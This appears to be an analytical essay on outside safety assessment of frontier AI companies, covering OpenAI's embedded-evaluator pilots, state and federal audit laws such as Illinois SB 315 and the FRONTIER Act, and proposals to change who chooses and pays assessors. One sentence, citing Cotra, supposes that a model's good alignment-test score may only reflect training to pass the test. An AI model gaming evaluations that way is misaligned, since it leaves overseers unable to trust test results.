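Karl Koch (2026) argues in a Fortune opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risks of letting AI companies police themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out and so has a clear position in the debate.

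A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee who shares them with an outsider without permission may break a contract even if the outsider is trustworthy. But whoever is right about these three people, others at OpenAI now have a reason to be careful around assessors. This matters especially to METR, which allegedly received the information and is now one of OpenAI's assessors.

OpenAI's list of approved employees could help, because people on it know that they may talk, but it doesn't help a worried employee whom OpenAI has left off. A better rule would let any employee speak to an assessor about safety without punishment, and leave the assessor responsible for keeping secrets. OpenAI could still control what the assessor published, so it would give up little security.

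### Whether limited access is better than none

The assessors at OpenAI knew that their access was limited when they signed. Apollo justifies going ahead by citing what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. On this view, an outsider who sees a third of the relevant evidence and says so leaves the public better informed than one who stays away. METR had no such right when it tested GPT-4 in 2023 under a non-disclosure agreement.

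Mowshowitz broadly agrees, calling the four organisations good choices and welcoming OpenAI's voluntary step, but fears that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

Their objection is stronger than it may seem, because limited access can do harm. A customer who hears that four outside organisations work inside OpenAI will probably not read Apollo's account of the limits. The developer gains a reputation for open assessment immediately, while the reports and their qualifications come months later. HireVue benefited similarly when it publicised a narrow audit as if the audit had covered its whole business. Other developers may also copy OpenAI's terms and call them normal.

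Gyges goes further and writes that embedding METR at Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Later evidence does not support this well, because Anthropic gave up its veto, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to do. Gyges is more convincing on capacity, since six people cannot follow everything that happens at a leading AI company. Anthropic can also end the arrangement if it chooses. Because of such limits, the Forum's signatories sensibly called embedded evaluation a complement to other oversight, not a replacement.

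The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts there is much to verify yet. Companies rarely make precise claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early, given the state of the science, to talk of auditing, and wants the evidence made public so that many people can argue about it.

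Apollo's four claims partly answer Cotra, because they give the assessor something definite to refute. METR's November report supports her, because hardly anyone outside METR and Anthropic can see and debate the redacted evidence. An embedded assessor can catch a misleading statement such as "not yet by a factor of 2", but outsiders need the evidence behind a conclusion to develop better methods of measuring risk.

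Before it signed, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. By those criteria, the pilot is already in some trouble. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

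The public learned this months before Apollo's reports were due, which is a point in favour of the right to disclose limits. The right will achieve more if it also leads OpenAI to widen access. Transluce's report should provide an early test, since it will list what Transluce's staff asked for during their six weeks and what OpenAI refused.

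## Audit laws and proposals to change who pays, 2025 to 2028

OpenAI was able to narrow Apollo's pilot because no law required it to give Apollo any access. Governments have begun to write rules for outside assessment, but these vary widely, and the strictest American state law does not require audits until 2028. Under the rules so far, developers choose their own assessors. Several proposals would have someone else choose the assessor or pay for the assessment.

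### What four sets of rules require

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states. Both laws only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. They don't set qualifications for assessors, limit their ties to developers or give them a right to see anything. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers risk these fines if they misdescribe their outside assessments, but not if the assessments are poor.

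The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent outsiders test any model that may pose a "systemic risk", in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but the developer runs the search and judges the candidates, so it has little reason to search hard.

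Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
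|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tests of models that may pose a systemic risk, with two exceptions | A yearly audit of compliance with the law's main safety section |
| Qualification | Expertise in the risk concerned and in testing models | Competence, including experience of working with experts on frontier AI safety |
| Independence | The evaluator must be independent of the developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on results |
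| Access | "Appropriate" access | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents |
| Publication | Available reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary | The developer publishes a summary and the report, with its own redactions |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

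A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Only the attorney general can sue for the Illinois fine. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations.

### How an Illinois audit would work

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed the law, which mostly means whether it followed its own safety framework. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the developer sets danger thresholds and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but the developer decides what to write about each. If it promises two days of testing for biological risks, the auditor can confirm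 that the two days of testing took place, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether two days were enough. The Northeastern audit of Pymetrics had the same limit.

The section that the auditor checks also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could make the audit more useful, because the auditor might have to compare a developer's public claims with its private documents, as METR did with Anthropic's statement about how much AI had sped up its research. But it is arguable whether a statement about the speed of research counts as one about catastrophic risk, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

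The independence rule would settle only some of the cases from autumn 2026. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, though it could audit OpenAI. Accenture's position is less clear because the law does not define a "financial interest", so a lawyer could argue either way about a partnership to sell Claude. The law also does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, or require a change of auditor or a cooling-off period. It does require the auditor to list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

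A developer could also shop for a favorable opinion by hiring one auditor for a private trial run and another for the official audit. The Illinois law requires the developer to publish the official report within 30 days of receiving it, but does not cover auditors who leave or lose the job before finishing. American public companies must tell the SEC when they change auditors and report recent disagreements with the one that left. Illinois could adopt a similar rule for AI developers at little cost.

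The state sees only the redacted report by default. The developer may cut trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify each cut as far as those concerns allow. Outside the company, only the auditor has an express right to check whether the cuts were fair. Auditors could partly fill this gap by commenting on the redactions, as METR does with Anthropic's.

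Illinois legislation protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not extend this protection to reports made to the outside auditor, so the OpenAI engineer in the earlier example would be safer reporting a problem to the attorney general than to the auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act

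In June 2026 members of Congress circulated a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would go further than Illinois's audit law and replace it. Under the draft, the government would license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private bodies that large developers would have to hire to audit and assess them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry critics objected to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

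In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit on nearly the same terms as in Illinois, except that the auditor could also demand access to staff and systems. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuous assessment.

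The IVO's job is wider than an Illinois auditor's because it must judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. Under the bill, they are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Judging adequacy addresses the main weakness of a compliance audit, but the bill's criterion is very vague. Two honest assessors could disagree about how many medical discoveries would justify a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster. The vagueness also leaves room for the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that even ordinary tests of AI often fail to measure what the assessor intended.

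The bill's reporting rules are much better than those in the contracts of 2026. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it. The IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access. The government could read the unredacted report and review any redaction that looked too broad. It could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, although the bill does not make such checks routine or random. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

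But the developer would still choose and pay the IVO. Licensing rules would require an IVO to show its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding, yet its main customers would be the few companies large enough to need it. A developer could also replace an IVO after a harsh report. This would not hide the report, which the government would already have, but other IVOs would see that the critical one had lost its contract and might soften their own reports.

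The bill also gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, because a small nonprofit could not pay a billion-dollar claim and might refuse the work. But immunity this broad removes most of the fear of being sued, some of which a cap on damages would have kept. DeFond and colleagues thought this fear helped to keep company auditors honest.

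The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

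If the federal bill passes, states could no longer impose their own rules on third-party auditing of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would face one set of rules instead of several. But there could be a gap in coverage, because IVO assessments would begin only a year after the government licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. The federal compliance audit would start one year after enactment, possibly later than the Illinois audit it would replace.

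### Licensed verifiers and the case for competition

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who calls it "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a very low risk of mass casualties, and licenses private regulators. Each developer must pay one of them for oversight. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcomes, and the government revokes the licence of any that fails. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

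Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the labs do and that fixed rules would soon be out of date, whereas private verifiers could hire technical staff and change their methods quickly. Fathom's (2026) press release on the FRONTIER Act warned of a widening gap between what AI models can do and people's ability to control them, and praised the bill as a framework for closing it. These are strong arguments against writing detailed tests into law but weaker ones for letting developers choose their verifiers, since a government could license the same private bodies and assign them itself.

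The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes the bills built on the idea because verifiers would compete for the approval of the companies they judge. A verifier can win business by using better methods, but also by lowering its standards, as the credit rating agencies seem to have done once issuers were paying them.

Hadfield would address this danger through licensing, and the FRONTIER Act follows that approach closely. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This works if the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones, which is hard when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict verifier leaves each developer with a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and a lenient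 one leaves a 1% chance. If each verifier oversees five developers for five years, the strict one has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 78% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is strict. The government would have to inspect the verifiers' work directly, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to delegate.

Even so, a licence is better than the current situation, in which anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. A multi-year pilot in Connecticut, created by the state's AI law of spring 2026, will provide some evidence about licensing. Under the pilot, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

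### A certificate as a legal defence

Some versions of the proposal would give certified developers a safe harbour. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 with Fathom's support, would have let a private body accredited by the state attorney general set safety standards. According to the Institute for Law & AI, developers that met those standards could have gained protection from tort liability, the duty to compensate people they harm. The bill failed in the 2025–26 session, but similar bills will probably be introduced.

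The incentive has serious arguments in its favor. A voluntary scheme has to offer developers something, or only those that are already careful will join. Courts have no settled standard of reasonable care in frontier AI, so a developer that spends heavily on safety can't be sure that a jury will give it credit after an accident. With certification, developers would know in advance what they had to do. Certification might also prevent harm, whereas a lawsuit usually begins after the harm is done.

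But a liability shield also makes a lenient assessor much more valuable to a developer. Suppose a model has a 2% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm, an expected $20 million a year, and a safeguard costing $15 million a year would remove the danger. A developer liable for the harm does better by buying the safeguard. If a lenient assessor gives it a full shield without the safeguard, the developer saves $15 million a year and the potential victims bear the expected loss of $20 million. The developer may still buy the safeguard to protect its reputation, but it no longer has a legal reason to do so.

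Tax opinions similarly increased the demand for lenient lawyers, but their protection was narrower because the taxpayer still had to pay the tax owed. A full liability shield would be like an opinion that also cancelled the tax, and it would leave accident victims uncompensated even though they had no say in choosing the assessor.

Congress later refused to count opinions from advisers who had helped to sell a tax shelter or taken payment from its promoters. A similar rule for AI certificates could exclude verifiers that helped to design the safeguards or have other business with the developer, and void the certificate if the developer withheld relevant facts. Excluding every verifier paid by the seller would be more difficult. In a tax shelter, the promoter and the client were different people, so the client could hire its own lawyer. An AI developer both sells the product and wants the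 legal protection, so the rule would exclude every verifier the developer hired, and someone else would have to pay.

Connecticut has chosen a weaker reward. A certificate there would help a company in court, but a victim could still win by showing that the company had been careless. Companies would still have some incentive to join, and a lenient verifier would do less damage. This seems the better design, at least until there is evidence that certificates predict safety.

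### Four ways to change who chooses or pays

The other main proposals take at least one of these powers from the developer.

| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through contributions to the fund |
| Assignment | A regulator or a lottery | Developers, directly or through a fund |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through its premium |
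| Government institute | The government, which does the testing itself | Taxpayers |

#### Pooled funding

The common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press in 2025 would collect 0.05% of each leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which the article compares to the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. The fund's income would grow with the industry, and a company spending $200 billion would pay $100 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select qualified assessors and move them between companies after a set period.

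The fund does not remove the conflict of interest, because its contributors may influence it. The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, should recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. The people running a fund that depends on voluntary contributions also have reason not to upset the largest contributor. The PCAOB avoids this problem with a compulsory levy, but its recent budget cuts show that a levy does not protect an inspector from politicians. The best evidence for a fund is the Gujarat trial, where central payment was only one of four changes.

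#### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

Assigning assessors to developers directly addresses opinion shopping. A lottery is harder to manipulate than a regulator's choice, since there is no official to lobby, but it ignores differences in assessors' skills. A regulator could match a biology specialist to a model with worrying biological abilities, but it could also favour assessors whose conclusions suited the government.

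Both methods guarantee work to listed assessors, so disputes shift to who qualifies for the list. Developers might lobby for entry requirements that exclude their toughest critics, and established assessors might lobby to keep out new competitors. The best evidence again comes from Gujarat. Franken's proposed assignment plan for credit ratings would have been a closer test for a rich industry, but the SEC never tried it.

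#### Liability insurance

The Institute for Law & AI prefers requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approved unsafe models would lose its own money, even if no regulator noticed its low standards.

Boilers are an encouraging precedent for developing inspection and insurance together. According to Tech Policy Press, after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now check cars and many other products in Germany. The example does not show how many explosions the insurance prevented. Boilers failed one at a time and fairly often, which let insurers learn from experience. A fault in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims in the same week, and nobody has data on the worst accidents. The article acknowledges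 that systemic and global risks make insurance difficult.

Insurers would have their own conflicts of interest. They compete for customers, so in a year without accidents a lenient insurer can undercut a strict one. An insurer's loss is also capped at the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an accident causes $10 billion of harm, the insurer bears 5% of the loss and has no more reason to prevent that accident than one costing $500 million. Insurance therefore suits moderate and fairly frequent harms better than catastrophes. It would also conflict with a safe harbour, because if a certificate removes a developer's liability, the insurer has little left to insure and little reason to check the model.

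#### Government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2024. It doesn't need developers' fees, which almost entirely removes the commercial self-interest threat. Its staff can also work with the security services on secrets that a private assessor could never see.

But the British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and ministers could press an institute to be tactful. The American equivalent depends even more on politicians. The Commerce Secretary created it, as the Washington Examiner notes, and the June draft would have given it a basis in law. Public funding also does not guarantee access, because companies choose whether to allow testing before release. The UK institute's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rushed, like Apollo's. Nobody has compared government and private testers on the same model under the same conditions,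 so the case for public testing still rests on incentives rather than results.

### A levy and a lottery, worked through

A hypothetical scheme combines several of these ideas. Five developers each need four assessments a year, one for each major model. A fund pays a fixed $3 million for each of the 20 assessments and chooses the assessor by lot from six qualified organisations. It also randomly selects one in five assessments and pays a second assessor $3 million to repeat each.

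The fund needs $60 million a year for the assessments, $12 million for the four repeats and $3 million for administration, a total of $75 million. The five developers spend $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion on AI. A levy of 0.025%, half the rate proposed in Tech Policy Press, would cover the total, with the largest developer paying $25 million and the smallest $5 million. The levy has to be compulsory because the largest developer would supply a third of the budget, and its threat to leave a voluntary scheme would be almost as powerful as a client's threat to change auditors.

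The fixed fee removes any reward for a favourable result, but an assessor can still save money by doing less work. Suppose skimping on an assessment saves it $1 million and a repeat test exposes a skimped report 80% of the time. Only one report in five gets a repeat test, so the chance of exposure is 16%. If an exposed assessor only has to return its $3 million fee, its expected loss is $480,000, and skimping is still profitable. The penalty would have to exceed $6.25 million to make skimping unprofitable. The fund could achieve this by suspending the assessor from the lottery, since each assessor earns an average of $12 million a year from the scheme, though part of that covers its costs.

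| Point of influence | Effect of the scheme |
|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Solved by the lottery, as long as developers do not control the list of qualified assessors |
| Payment | Mostly solved, because no developer can raise, cut or withhold a fee |
| Scope | Not solved unless the fund or a regulator sets the questions |
| Access | Not solved without a legal right to models, records and staff |
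| Facts taken on trust | Partly solved, because a repeat test can catch a wrong measurement but not a false record that both assessors rely on |
| Publication | Not solved unless the fund, and not the developer, publishes the results |

So a scheme that changed only who chooses and pays the assessor would leave at least three of the six points largely unaddressed. The FRONTIER Act would give assessors a right of access, widen the scope and limit the developer's control over redactions, but it would let the developer choose and pay the assessor. The two approaches would work well together. Congress could keep the bill's reporting rules and have the Commerce Department assign licensed IVOs at random and pay them from a levy.

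A shortage of assessors would damage the scheme. If each of the six can do four jobs a year, together they can do 24, just enough for the 20 assessments and four repeats. If one closed or a developer bought it, capacity would fall to 20, and the fund would have to delay some assessments or drop every repeat. Developers waiting to release a model would push the fund to drop the repeats, which are the scheme's only check on the assessors.

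The lottery also needs enough eligible assessors. With six, a developer has a one in six chance of drawing the most lenient. But if an assessment needs biology expertise that only three have, and one of them has a commercial partnership with the developer, two remain and the chance rises to one in two. The one not drawn must then do any repeat test. The two would check each other's work year after year, and each would know that if it judged the other harshly, the other could soon do the same. A government institute could do the repeat tests instead, where its independence would matter most.

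Paying more could attract new assessors, but training them takes years and developers would be bidding for the same people. The FRONTIER Act would at least have GAO report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence. It would also let an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result. This would make scarce skills available to more assessors, but if all six sent their biology questions to the same laboratory, the same people would do that testing whichever assessor the lottery picked.
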